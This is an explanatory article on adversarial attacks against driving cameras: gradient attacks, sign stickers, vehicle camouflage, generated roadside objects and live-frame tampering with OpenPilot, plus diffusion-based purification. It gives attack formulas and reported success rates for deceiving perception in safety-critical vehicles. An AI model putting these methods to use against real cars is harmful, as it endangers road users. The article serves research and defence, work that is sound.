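# Adversarial attacks on camera perception in automated driving, and diffusion models as a defence

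## Camera perception, adversarial examples and diffusion models

Cars with automated driving functions use cameras and neural networks to find other road users, read signs and stay in lane. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are tuned during training on example images with known answers. In 2013 researchers found that a small, carefully chosen change to an image can make a neural network give a wrong answer while a person still reads the image correctly. An input deliberately altered like this is called an adversarial example. Diffusion models are also neural networks, best known for generating pictures from a text prompt. They work by removing noise, so several research groups have proposed using them as a filter between a car's camera and its driving software.

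### From camera frame to steering command

A camera delivers many frames a second. The software receives each frame as a grid of pixels, with three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri divide the software that processes these values into perception (what is around the car), planning (where to go) and control (how to steer, accelerate and brake to get there).

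Cars differ in how much they depend on cameras. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* that radar usually tracks the positions of nearby vehicles, lidar measures distances with pulses of light, and cameras detect traffic lights, signs, other vehicles and the drivable path. Tesla deliberately omits lidar and radar, as Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note, so its cars depend entirely on camera images.

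A camera perception system runs several tasks on the same frame. An object detector, such as one of the widely used YOLO family, locates cars, pedestrians and signs. The detector may also read the signs, or a separate classifier may label a small crop containing the sign. A classifier gives each possible label a score and outputs the label with the highest one. Most research on adversarial examples uses classifiers because they are the simplest to attack and evaluate. Another network, or another branch of the same one, marks the lane lines. Depth is harder because a single camera does not measure distance, so a network has to estimate it from cues such as how large a car appears and how far below the horizon it touches the road. Cars with several cameras often merge the views into one map of the surroundings as seen from above. BEVFormer, a model for this bird's-eye view, combines images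 from the different cameras with information from earlier frames.

All of this is repeated for each frame. A tracker then links the results over time, so that boxes around the same pedestrian in successive frames are treated as one object with a position and a speed. Trackers commonly need a few consistent detections before they add a new object, and they keep an existing object through a few missed detections, so an error in a single frame may never reach the planner. The planner uses the tracked objects and the lanes to choose a path and a speed, and the controller turns these into commands.

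Real systems do not always separate the stages. OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma.ai, runs a single network called Supercombo, which takes camera images and outputs the lane lines, the vehicle ahead and a plan. OpenPilot is a "Level 2" system, meaning that it steers and controls speed but a human driver has to supervise. Older research models such as DAVE-2 and PilotNet go straight from the image to a driving action. In such designs there may be no bounding box to inspect, and a successful attack shows up as a wrong distance or path.

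### Boxes, confidence and scores

A detector outputs a list in which each entry contains a rectangle around a supposed object (the box), a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The raw list usually has far more entries than the scene has objects, so the software drops everything below a confidence threshold and, where several boxes of the same class overlap heavily, typically keeps only the one with the highest confidence. In a hiding attack, the attacker only has to push a pedestrian's confidence below the threshold to remove the pedestrian from the output, without making the network assign a different class. A creating attack makes the detector report an object that is not there.

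Evaluators decide whether a box is correct by comparing it with one that a human annotator drew. They measure the match by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. The usual pass mark is 0.5, which a box of the right size meets even if it is shifted sideways by up to a third of its width.

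The standard summary score, mAP@0.5, builds on this. For each class, the evaluator ranks all the detector's boxes over the whole test set by confidence and works down the list. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box by at least 0.5 and no higher-ranked box has already claimed that object. Each point in the list has a precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and a recall (the share of true objects found so far). The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision, and its mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP). Chen and colleagues set their detector to look for stop signs only, so their mAP is the average precision for that one class. For the distance to the car ahead, they used an error in metres instead, since distance estimates can't be counted as right or wrong.

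mAP sums up a detector's behaviour over every possible threshold, while a car runs at one. A fall of ten points does not mean that the car misses ten per cent more pedestrians, and a small fall can hide a bad one on the objects that matter most.

Two other common measures are robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still gets right, and attack success rate, the share on which the attacker reaches the goal. The two often don't add up to 100%. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right, and still gets 450 of those right after an attack. Robust accuracy is 45%, but the attack success rate is 50% if the attacker targeted only the 900 images the model originally got right. If the goal was a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign, the success rate could be far lower even though the car is no safer.

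### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

Write $x$ for an image with its values scaled to run from 0 to 1, $y$ for the correct label and $f$ for the model. An adversarial example is a changed image $x+\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The second condition says that no single value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. A common choice is 8/255, which lets each brightness value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. The budget only roughly captures the requirement that a person should still read the image correctly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define the attack more generally, through a set of allowed perturbations. The per-pixel limit defines one such set, and they call for better notions of visual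 similarity. An adversarial patch, a printed or pasted region whose pixels may change without limit, fits the general definition with a different set.

The quickest way to find a suitable $\delta$ comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network requires a loss $J(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is large when the network with weights $\theta$ answers badly on $x$. The training procedure computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient) and moves the weights so that the loss falls. The attack uses the same machinery the other way round. It leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves the pixels so that the loss rises:

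$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so every pixel can change by the full amount allowed. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. With a limit of 0.007, less than two brightness steps, Goodfellow and colleagues changed how GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier at the time, classified a photograph without visibly altering the image.

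It may seem odd that changes this small can do anything. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, and let the weights have an average size of 0.001. The attacker raises each input by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same way. The total shift is

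$$\varepsilon \times m \times n = \tfrac{8}{255}\times 0.001\times 150{,}528 \approx 4.7,$$

with $m$ for the average weight size and $n$ for the number of inputs. If the model converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, a shift of 4.7 is enough to go from 91% sure that there is a stop sign to 9%.

If the direction of each change is instead chosen at random, the changes are as large as before but mostly cancel. With weights all of the same size, the typical shift grows with the square root of $n$ and comes to about 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller than before. A network can therefore cope well with a grainy picture but fail on one with much fainter changes that all push its output in the wrong direction, so good results under random noise are very weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

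The argument assumes that the average size of the weights stays roughly constant as the number of inputs grows, but nothing guarantees this. It also concerns linear models, and deep networks are not linear. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) still described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption. Many networks are made up of a huge number of linear pieces, and if the explanation held as stated, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries between pieces than a path in a random direction. The worked case correctly shows how tiny changes add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

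If the function bends along the way, it makes sense to check the direction more than once. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big).$$

After each step, the projection $\Pi$ clips every value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can run it from several such points and keep the best result. Auto-PGD, a later version, adjusts the step size as it runs.

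PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed change, but Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that it comes close. They restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. They added that isolated worse points might exist, and their images were small (handwritten digits and photographs of 32 by 32 pixels). Still, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

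Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on the training images while training is still under way, and adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly on the altered images too. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues the task is to find weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

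### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can touch

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, which both methods need to compute the gradient. Assuming this access may be unrealistic for a closed commercial system, but it is reasonable for OpenPilot, whose code is open. It is also the sensible assumption for testing, because a defence that relies on the attacker not knowing the model fails once the weights leak.

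A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, but can build a substitute and use adversarial examples made for it against the real model. This often works because, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, models with different architectures and training data frequently misclassify the same adversarial example. The attacker can also query the real model and watch its output. SimBA, one of the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, picks a random direction, such as a single pixel or a single wave pattern, tries a small step forwards and a small step backwards along it, and keeps whichever lowers the probability of the correct answer. It then repeats this with other directions, which takes many queries.

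When a defence filters images before they reach the detector, "white-box" becomes ambiguous, because an attacker might know every weight of the detector and nothing about the filter. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of both. A defence that looks excellent against an attacker who knows only the detector can do poorly against an adaptive attack. For this reason, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) argue in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that a test of such a defence must cover the filter, including any randomness it uses, as well as the classifier behind it.

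Attacks also differ in what the attacker can reach. A digital attack edits the numbers in the frame after the camera has recorded them. It can set each pixel exactly, but on a real car it requires a way into the data between the camera and the network. A physical attack changes the scene, for instance with a printed patch on a sign, and needs no access to the car. It is less precise, because printer colours are inexact, the car approaches from changing distances and angles, and the lighting varies. A budget of 8/255 makes little sense here, since a camera can't be relied on to faithfully record a change to the scene of only 3% of a pixel's range. A physical attacker is limited instead by the size and position of the altered area, and by whether passers-by find it suspicious.

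### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to undo damage that somebody else inflicts in a controlled way. The damage is Gaussian noise, the random grain that results from adding an independent draw from a bell curve to each value. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version on which much later work builds, usually under the abbreviation DDPM. From a clean image $x$ it makes a noisy image at step $t$ as follows:

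$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;z .$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise, and $a_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so the image fades as the noise grows. (Ho and colleagues write $\bar\alpha_t$ for $a_t$, and others write $\alpha_t$.) Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and image values from −1 to 1. With their schedule, the image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise 0.32 at step 100. At step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and by step 1,000 the image's weight is 0.006, so nothing recognisable remains.

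The formula gives the noisy image at any step directly, which keeps training simple. The procedure takes an image from the training set, picks a step $t$ and some noise $z$ at random, and mixes the image and noise into $x_t$. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise, $\hat z_\theta(x_t,t)$. The loss is the squared difference between the actual and predicted noise, $\|z-\hat z_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. *Image Generation Models* (2026) still presents DDPM training in this form. Training uses no labels or adversarial examples, but the network must learn a great deal about what images look like to separate the noise from the image.

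If the noise is known, the clean image follows by rearranging the noising formula. Putting the prediction in place of the true noise gives an estimate in one step:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\hat z_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}} .$$

When there is little noise this works well. When there is a lot, many different clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, and a network trained on squared error tends towards their average, which looks blurred. To get a sharp picture, the model has to go in stages. DDPM sampling starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and moves back one step at a time:

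$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\;\hat z_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z' .$$

The number $\beta_t$ is the small amount of noise that step $t$ added to the image during noising. It rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 in the schedule above, and $a_t$ is the product of the factors $1-\beta$ up to step $t$. Each denoising step subtracts a little of the predicted noise and rescales the result. Every step but the last then adds a little fresh noise $z'$, so two runs from the same starting point give different pictures. Ho and colleagues observed that large shapes settle first and details last.

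A diffusion model can also start from an existing photograph that has been partly noised, and denoise it from there. This is the basis of purification, the use of a generative model to clean an image before perception. Denoising from a low step loses only fine detail, while denoising from a high step preserves only the broad layout and the model generates the rest. Ho and colleagues noised pairs of portraits to step 500, blended them and denoised the result. This produced convincing faces that varied smoothly in pose, skin tone, hairstyle and expression, but not in eyewear. Starting from a higher step gave coarser and more varied blends.

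A thousand passes through a large network, one after the other, take time. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, reported about 20 hours for 50,000 tiny images of 32 by 32 pixels on a single graphics card, a job that an older type of image generator finished in under a minute. Their remedy, DDIM, uses the same trained network and changes only the sampling. At each step it computes the one-step estimate $\hat x_0$ and then adds noise back to it, at the level of an earlier step $s$:

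$$x_s = \sqrt{a_s}\;\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-a_s}\;\hat z_\theta(x_t,t) .$$

The sampler adds back the predicted noise instead of drawing fresh noise, so the whole run is deterministic and the same starting point always gives the same picture. It can also add a mix of predicted and fresh noise. Because $s$ need not be $t-1$, the sampler can skip most of the steps, and *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives about 50 steps instead of 1,000 as a common choice. Skipping more steps saves more time but lowers quality somewhat.

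Some papers describe the diffusion process in continuous time, with a stochastic differential equation in place of discrete steps. Du and colleagues present both versions. In the continuous version, the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image would have to change to become more probable. The score equals the predicted noise with its sign reversed, divided by $\sqrt{1-a_t}$, so it carries the same information.

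### Filling a gap, and working on a smaller image

Inpainting means replacing one region of an image with something plausible while the rest stays as it is. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, showed that an ordinary diffusion model can do this without any special training. Let $m$ be a mask with the value 1 on the pixels to keep and 0 in the gap. At every step of the backward run the method makes two versions of the next image. For the pixels to keep, it takes the original photograph and noises it to the level that the run has reached. For the gap, it takes whatever the model generates. Then it joins them along the mask:

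$$x_{t-1} = m\odot x^{\text{keep}}_{t-1} + (1-m)\odot x^{\text{new}}_{t-1} .$$

At the next step the model receives the joined image, so the known surroundings influence what grows in the gap.

On its own this gave disappointing results. In one example, the gap in a picture of a dog was filled with fur that matched the dog's coat but made no sense as part of a dog. The method adds noise to the known part without taking account of what the model has just generated next to it, so each step introduces a new mismatch along the border. Lugmayr and colleagues' fix was to repeat stretches of the process. After some denoising steps, the method adds noise back to the joined image and denoises it again, which gives the model more chances to make the two parts match. Their final setting used 250 steps, with jumps of 10 steps and 10 repetitions. More repetitions brought little further benefit, and each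 one takes time. The mask can have any shape, but a person or another system has to supply it, because the method cannot identify which region needs replacing.

The other way to save computation is to run the diffusion model on a compressed version of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, observed that most of the information in a digital image describes detail that people cannot perceive, and that a diffusion model in pixel space has to process all of it at every step. They first train an encoder, which compresses the image to a smaller grid of numbers (the latent), and a decoder, which turns the latent back into an image. The diffusion model then adds and removes noise only on latents, with the same loss as before. The encoder runs once at the start if there is an image to work from, and the decoder runs once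 at the end.

The saving depends on the compression factor. A factor of 8 along each side turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64, which has 64 times fewer positions to process at each step. Rombach and colleagues also added a way to steer the model with text or other inputs, and the Stable Diffusion family of image generators grew out of this work. Compression loses some information, so an image that passes through the encoder and decoder comes back slightly altered even without any diffusion, and heavier compression alters it more. This may not matter in a portrait, but a distant road sign 16 pixels across has only two by two positions in such a grid, and the decoder has to rebuild the sign from those.

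## How attackers alter what the camera sees

FGSM and PGD compute changes for one fixed image, but a road sign looks different in each frame that a moving car's camera records. Much of the research on physical attacks is about finding changes that work despite these differences.

### Why digital perturbations seldom survive, and how EOT helps

Distance alone can greatly weaken an attack. Suppose a sign is 100 pixels wide when the car is close, and an attack has made each of those pixels slightly lighter or darker. From four times as far away, the sign is only 25 pixels wide, so each pixel covers an area that filled 16 pixels up close. The lighter and darker spots in that area largely average out, and the network receives a nearly normal image of the sign. A change of angle moves the pattern relative to the pixel grid, which weakens the attack to a similar degree.

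Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that ordinary digital attacks alter the background as well as the object. An attacker can't alter the background on a real road, where it changes as the car moves.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts how researchers disagreed for a while about whether these obstacles protected real systems. Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that printed adversarial images could still fool a classifier through a phone camera. Lu and colleagues objected in 2017 that such attacks were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view, but two groups soon produced attacks that worked despite such changes.

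One of these groups introduced expectation over transformation, or EOT. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, optimise the attack over a whole range of possible views at once. Let $T$ be a distribution of transformations $t$, such as rotations, changes of size or brightness, and added noise. Each one turns the altered input $x'$ into something that a camera might record. The attack then looks for

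$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\, d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the log-probability of the attacker's chosen wrong label $y^*$, averaged over the views. The second penalises the visible difference between the altered and original versions, measured after the transformation, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. At every step the attacker draws a new batch of transformations and follows the average of their gradients. A pattern that works from only one angle adds little to that average, so the search moves towards patterns that work from most angles.

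The transformation can also be a complete 3D rendering. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface texture plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues used this to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, and as a turtle in 2. The attack was less successful on a baseball with "espresso" as the target label, which was classified as espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. The researchers had full access to the classifier, and their experiments did not involve driving.

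Athalye and colleagues found that an EOT attack generally needs a larger change when it has to work across a wider range of transformations. A pattern meant to work from 40 metres down to 5, in sun and in rain, is therefore likely to be plainly visible. The attacker can sample only an approximation of the real distribution of views, but this was good enough in Athalye and colleagues' experiments. EOT's averaging works for any kind of randomness, including noise that a defence adds on purpose.

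### The stop-sign stickers of 2017

The best-known attack on traffic signs is now mainly of historical interest, but later work still borrows its structure. Eykholt and colleagues called it Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p+\text{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big).$$

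The mask $M_x$ is a grid with ones where the perturbation may appear and zeros elsewhere. It confines the changes to the sign and determines their shape. Eykholt and colleagues chose shapes that resemble graffiti because people are used to seeing graffiti on signs and ignore it. The first term of the objective keeps the masked perturbation small.

NPS, the non-printability score, deals with the printer. Given a set $P$ of colours that the printer can reproduce and the set $R(\delta)$ of colours in the perturbation, it is

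$$\text{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'| .$$

Each colour's penalty is a product, so if the colour exactly matches a printable one, one factor is zero and the penalty is zero. The penalty grows as the colour gets further from every printable colour.

The last term averages over views, much as in EOT. $J$ is the classifier's loss for the wrong label $y^*$, so a low value means the attack is working. The images $x_i$ come from $X^V$, which mixes real photographs of the sign at different distances and angles with synthetic variations such as crops and brightness changes. $T_i$ warps the perturbation to match the sign's position in image $i$. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs because they suspected synthetic transformations alone would miss some physical effects.

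"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" describes tests on a small classifier trained for the study on 17 common types of American road sign. In a stationary test, black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the classifier output "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of angle and distance, which ranged from 5 to 40 feet. In a drive-by test, with a smartphone camera on a car travelling at up to 20 mph, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second classifier, based on German signs, classified the stop sign as "Speed Limit 80" in 87.5% of the frames.

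The stop sign that was misread as a speed limit became widely known outside the field, but reports often left out the test conditions. The attackers knew the classifier's weights, and they cropped the sign out of each image by hand, whereas a car would use a detector. With looser, partly random crops, the share of images that the first classifier read as the intended speed limit fell to 70% on average, although it misread 90% in some way. Some margins were narrow even in the stationary test. At 5 feet and an angle of 15 degrees, for example, the confidence was 0.39 for the speed limit and 0.30 for the stop sign.

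Detectors were harder to fool at first. According to *Adversarial camera stickers*, Lu and colleagues tested the RP2 signs on leading detectors of the time, which still found the stop signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of RP2 did fool a YOLO detector. More recently, *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) looked for a single arrangement of black or white stickers that works on many different signs, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one for each.

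### Hiding objects and creating false ones

A detector is harder to attack than a classifier because it proposes many overlapping boxes for the same object. A hiding attack that suppresses one box achieves nothing if the next one survives. A common way to express the goal is to minimise the highest confidence among all boxes on the object, averaged over views:

$$\min_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\max_i\, c_i\big(t(x')\big)\Big],$$

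where $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$. A creating attack instead raises the confidence of one chosen class. Either can take the form of an adversarial patch, and the patch need not resemble anything. A physical patch requires access to the scene and usually to the weights of the target model or a similar one. Photographs of printed patches make up the APRICOT benchmark, which researchers use to test defences that locate and repaint them.

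In digital tests of attacks meant to hide stop signs, Chen and colleagues found that YOLOv8 missed about four signs in ten under FGSM (61% recall). Recall was 63% under plain Gaussian noise and 89% under Auto-PGD, normally the strongest of the three. An optimised attack should not do worse than random noise of similar strength, so the Auto-PGD result is probably due more to the settings, or to a loss that did not suit the detector, than to resistance to a determined attacker.

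Even a successful hiding attack may not produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, argue that changing the detected class of the car ahead, or the detector's confidence in it, does not necessarily make cruise control accelerate dangerously. The controller acts on distance and relative speed, so depth estimates are an attractive target, and many recent attacks aim at them.

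### Camouflage for whole vehicles

*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) claims to be the first printed attack on depth estimation. The patch disturbed the estimated depth around its location, and it was optimised under changes of perspective, scale and position, as in EOT. However, a flat patch disappears from view when the camera moves round the object.

Camouflage covers the object's entire surface. The attacker optimises a texture on a 3D model, renders it from many viewpoints and in different conditions, and adjusts it until the depth network gives wrong distances in most of the renderings. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a texture designed to work on different types of vehicle, and in rain and fog. Printed textures on physical model vehicles caused depth errors of over 10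 metres, though this test did not involve traffic on a public road. The attacker needs to control the camouflaged vehicle's appearance, but not the victim's software.

A second camera does not remove the problem. A stereo system finds the same point in a left and a right image and calculates its distance from the horizontal shift between them:

$$Z=\frac{f\,B}{d}.$$

$Z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $B$ the spacing between the cameras and $d$ the disparity, which is a point's shift between the two images. Strange colours on a car do not affect the distance estimate as long as the system matches the same points in both images. An attack has to cause wrong matches, and its texture has to look as intended from both camera positions at once.

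*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) presents what it calls the first physical attack on stereo matching in automated driving to use a texture on the target's surface. Its renderer places the textured object in both views with the correct disparity, so the texture is optimised on images that match what a real pair of cameras would record. The "merging attack" makes the object's estimated depth blend into the background, effectively hiding it from a system that relies on distance. The tests covered digital simulations and real stereo captures under varying light, weather and viewpoints. In a full perception system, the textures led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning. These failures are stronger evidence than a wrong depth map alone, and they weaken the assumption that stereo geometry is itself a safeguard.

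### Changes to the road surface

Lane attacks target the network that detects lane lines. Stickers or a patch on the road shift the predicted line, so lane centring steers towards the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues list two earlier attacks on Level 2 systems, one using road stickers and the other a road patch, both with patterns computed in advance. Only the road-patch study took account of emergency braking, and neither considered driver intervention, which matters because Level 2 systems require constant supervision. Lane attacks affect steering but not speed control. Changes that look like part of the scene can also mislead models that build road maps from camera images.

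A pattern on the road can also shift the estimated distance of a car standing beyond it, because a network that estimates depth from a single image uses the road's geometry as a cue. The AdvRM attack does this with a road patch. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, tested AdvRM on 459 scenes from KITTI, a set of recorded drives. (This is not the Chen team that tested OpenPilot.) Averaged over five depth networks, the patch made the target appear 18% further away. The increase ranged from 31% on MonoDepth2, an older convolutional network, to 4% on DepthAnything, a newer transformer-based network. The test was digital, and the patch was computed with access to the networks.

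### Everyday objects that distort distance

The Shanghai team's December 2025 attack uses a diffusion model to generate an ordinary-looking object, such as a traffic cone or a pile of leaves, in place of the conspicuous patch. The method first identifies the regions of the image that most affect the target's estimated depth. It perturbs regions outside the target one at a time by gradient ascent, then ranks them by how much the depth estimate changes.

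A vision-language model then suggests an object that would be plausible in the chosen place, and a diffusion model for inpainting draws it. At each denoising step the method computes the one-step estimate of the finished picture and passes it to the depth network. The attack loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\big\|f_{M_T}(z)-\lambda f_{M_T}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $f_{M_T}$ is the estimated depth over the target, $x$ is the original scene, and $z$ is the scene with the new object. All the experiments use $\lambda=2$, so the loss is lowest when the target appears twice as far away as in the original scene.

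Adding the gradient $\delta$ of this loss directly to the denoising process produced visible artefacts. The method instead multiplies it by the Jacobian $J_s$, a matrix that describes how the diffusion model's score responds to small changes in the noisy image. Directions that the diffusion model associates with coherent image content become stronger, while directions that look like disorder become weaker. The full matrix would be enormous, but its product with $\delta$ is enough, and the difference between two network outputs gives a good approximation:

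$$J_s\,\delta\approx s(z_t)-s(z_t-\delta).$$

The figures below are relative shifts in the target's estimated depth on the KITTI scenes, where 0.46 means 46% further away. The averages are calculated from the five columns.

| Attack | MonoDepth2 | DepthHints | ManyDepth | MonoDEVSNet | DepthAnything | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvRM road patch | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
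| One generated object | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Two generated objects | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Four generated objects | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

With four objects, a car estimated to be 20 metres away would appear, on average, to be 29.2 metres away. The paper describes this as consistently better than AdvRM, but it compares four objects with one road patch. A single generated object did worse than the patch on average and beat it on only two of the five networks. Its clearest advantage was on DepthAnything, where the patch had almost no effect.

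The objects' effect depends on the attack gradient and the choice of regions, not just on something new appearing in the scene. The full method shifted MonoDepth2's estimate by 0.59. Four objects drawn without the gradient shifted it by −0.04, and using the gradient with randomly chosen regions shifted it by 0.12.

For the physical test, the team printed one object per scene and recorded it at a dedicated test site with a camera on an experimental vehicle. Between the digital and physical versions, the shift fell from 0.21 to 0.18 for a cyclist, from 0.55 to 0.42 for a pedestrian, and from 0.14 to 0.11 for a vehicle. The attack lost between a seventh and a quarter of its effect, which the team attributes to printing and colour errors, imprecise placement, and changes in light, shadow and exposure. They suggest that pedestrians were affected most because depth networks rely more on local appearance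 for small objects. That is plausible, but three scenarios with a different object in each are too few to confirm it.

The attacker needs the depth network's gradients, and the team leaves black-box attacks to future work. They measured realism with an automatic score for how well the object matched its text description, which doesn't show how suspicious it would look to a passer-by. Diffusion-based defences could struggle with this approach because a purifier removes features that are unlikely under a model of natural images, and a similar model produced these objects.

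### Patches that follow the car ahead

A printed pattern cannot change once it is in place. CAP-Attack, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed against adaptive cruise control, recomputes its perturbation while the car is moving. The goal is to make the car ahead appear further away than it is. The attack stays within that car's bounding box and minimises

$$\sum_{d\in RD_t}-\nabla g(d,\theta)+\lambda\,\|\Delta_t\|_p .$$

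$RD_t$ is the series of distances that the network with weights $\theta$ predicts at time $t$, $g$ is a polynomial fitted to their trend, and $\Delta_t$ is the perturbation. The first term pushes the trend upwards. Zhou and colleagues use the slope rather than the distance because a sudden jump might trigger an anomaly detector. The second term keeps the perturbation faint.

Here "patch" refers to the shape of the altered region, since the pixel changes are tightly limited, unlike those in a printed patch. In simulation, the largest change was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under four brightness steps out of 255. The limits come from the noise settings of the Kalman filter, which combines camera and radar measurements based on their expected noise. The filter is less likely to correct a change within that expected noise. In a study, 30 participants could barely see the changes.

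The main technical difficulty is time, because OpenPilot receives a new frame every 50 milliseconds, which is too short for a long optimisation from scratch. The method first estimates which pixels in the box most affect the predicted distance and changes only those. When the next frame arrives, it shifts the perturbation by as much as the centre of the box has moved, resizes it and continues optimising from the previous values, so the small improvements made in each frame accumulate.

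Zhou and colleagues tested this on a 2020 Lexus with a Comma 3 device running OpenPilot. With the Lexus parked 10 to 50 metres behind another car, the attack changed the estimated distance by 16.2 metres on average. In driving tests, they ran two copies of the network and gave the altered frames only to the second. This raised the second copy's estimates by 15.3 metres on average. They also let the attack affect the controls, in simulation and in a test with a dummy car.

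This attack requires far more access than putting a sticker on a sign. The attacker has to know the system in detail and be able to read and rewrite live camera frames, which Zhou and colleagues achieved through a malicious software update. Someone with that much access could perhaps tamper with the acceleration commands directly. Zhou and colleagues answer that small errors in the images cause gradual changes, which the driver and the safety systems take longer to notice. That is a reasonable argument for studying the attack, but CAP-Attack provides little evidence about what a stranger at the roadside could do.

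In later OpenPilot tests on recorded video, Chen and colleagues found that CAP-Attack caused an average error of 29.62 metres when the car ahead was within 20 metres, but only 6.4 to 6.8 metres at longer ranges. A nearby car fills more of the image, which gives the attacker more pixels to change. At close range, random noise caused an error of only 0.30 metres, while Auto-PGD caused 34.45 metres, more than CAP-Attack. The Auto-PGD result does not apply directly to live video, where Zhou and colleagues could allow the method only five iterations per frame. Xugui Zhou is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

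### Interference at the camera

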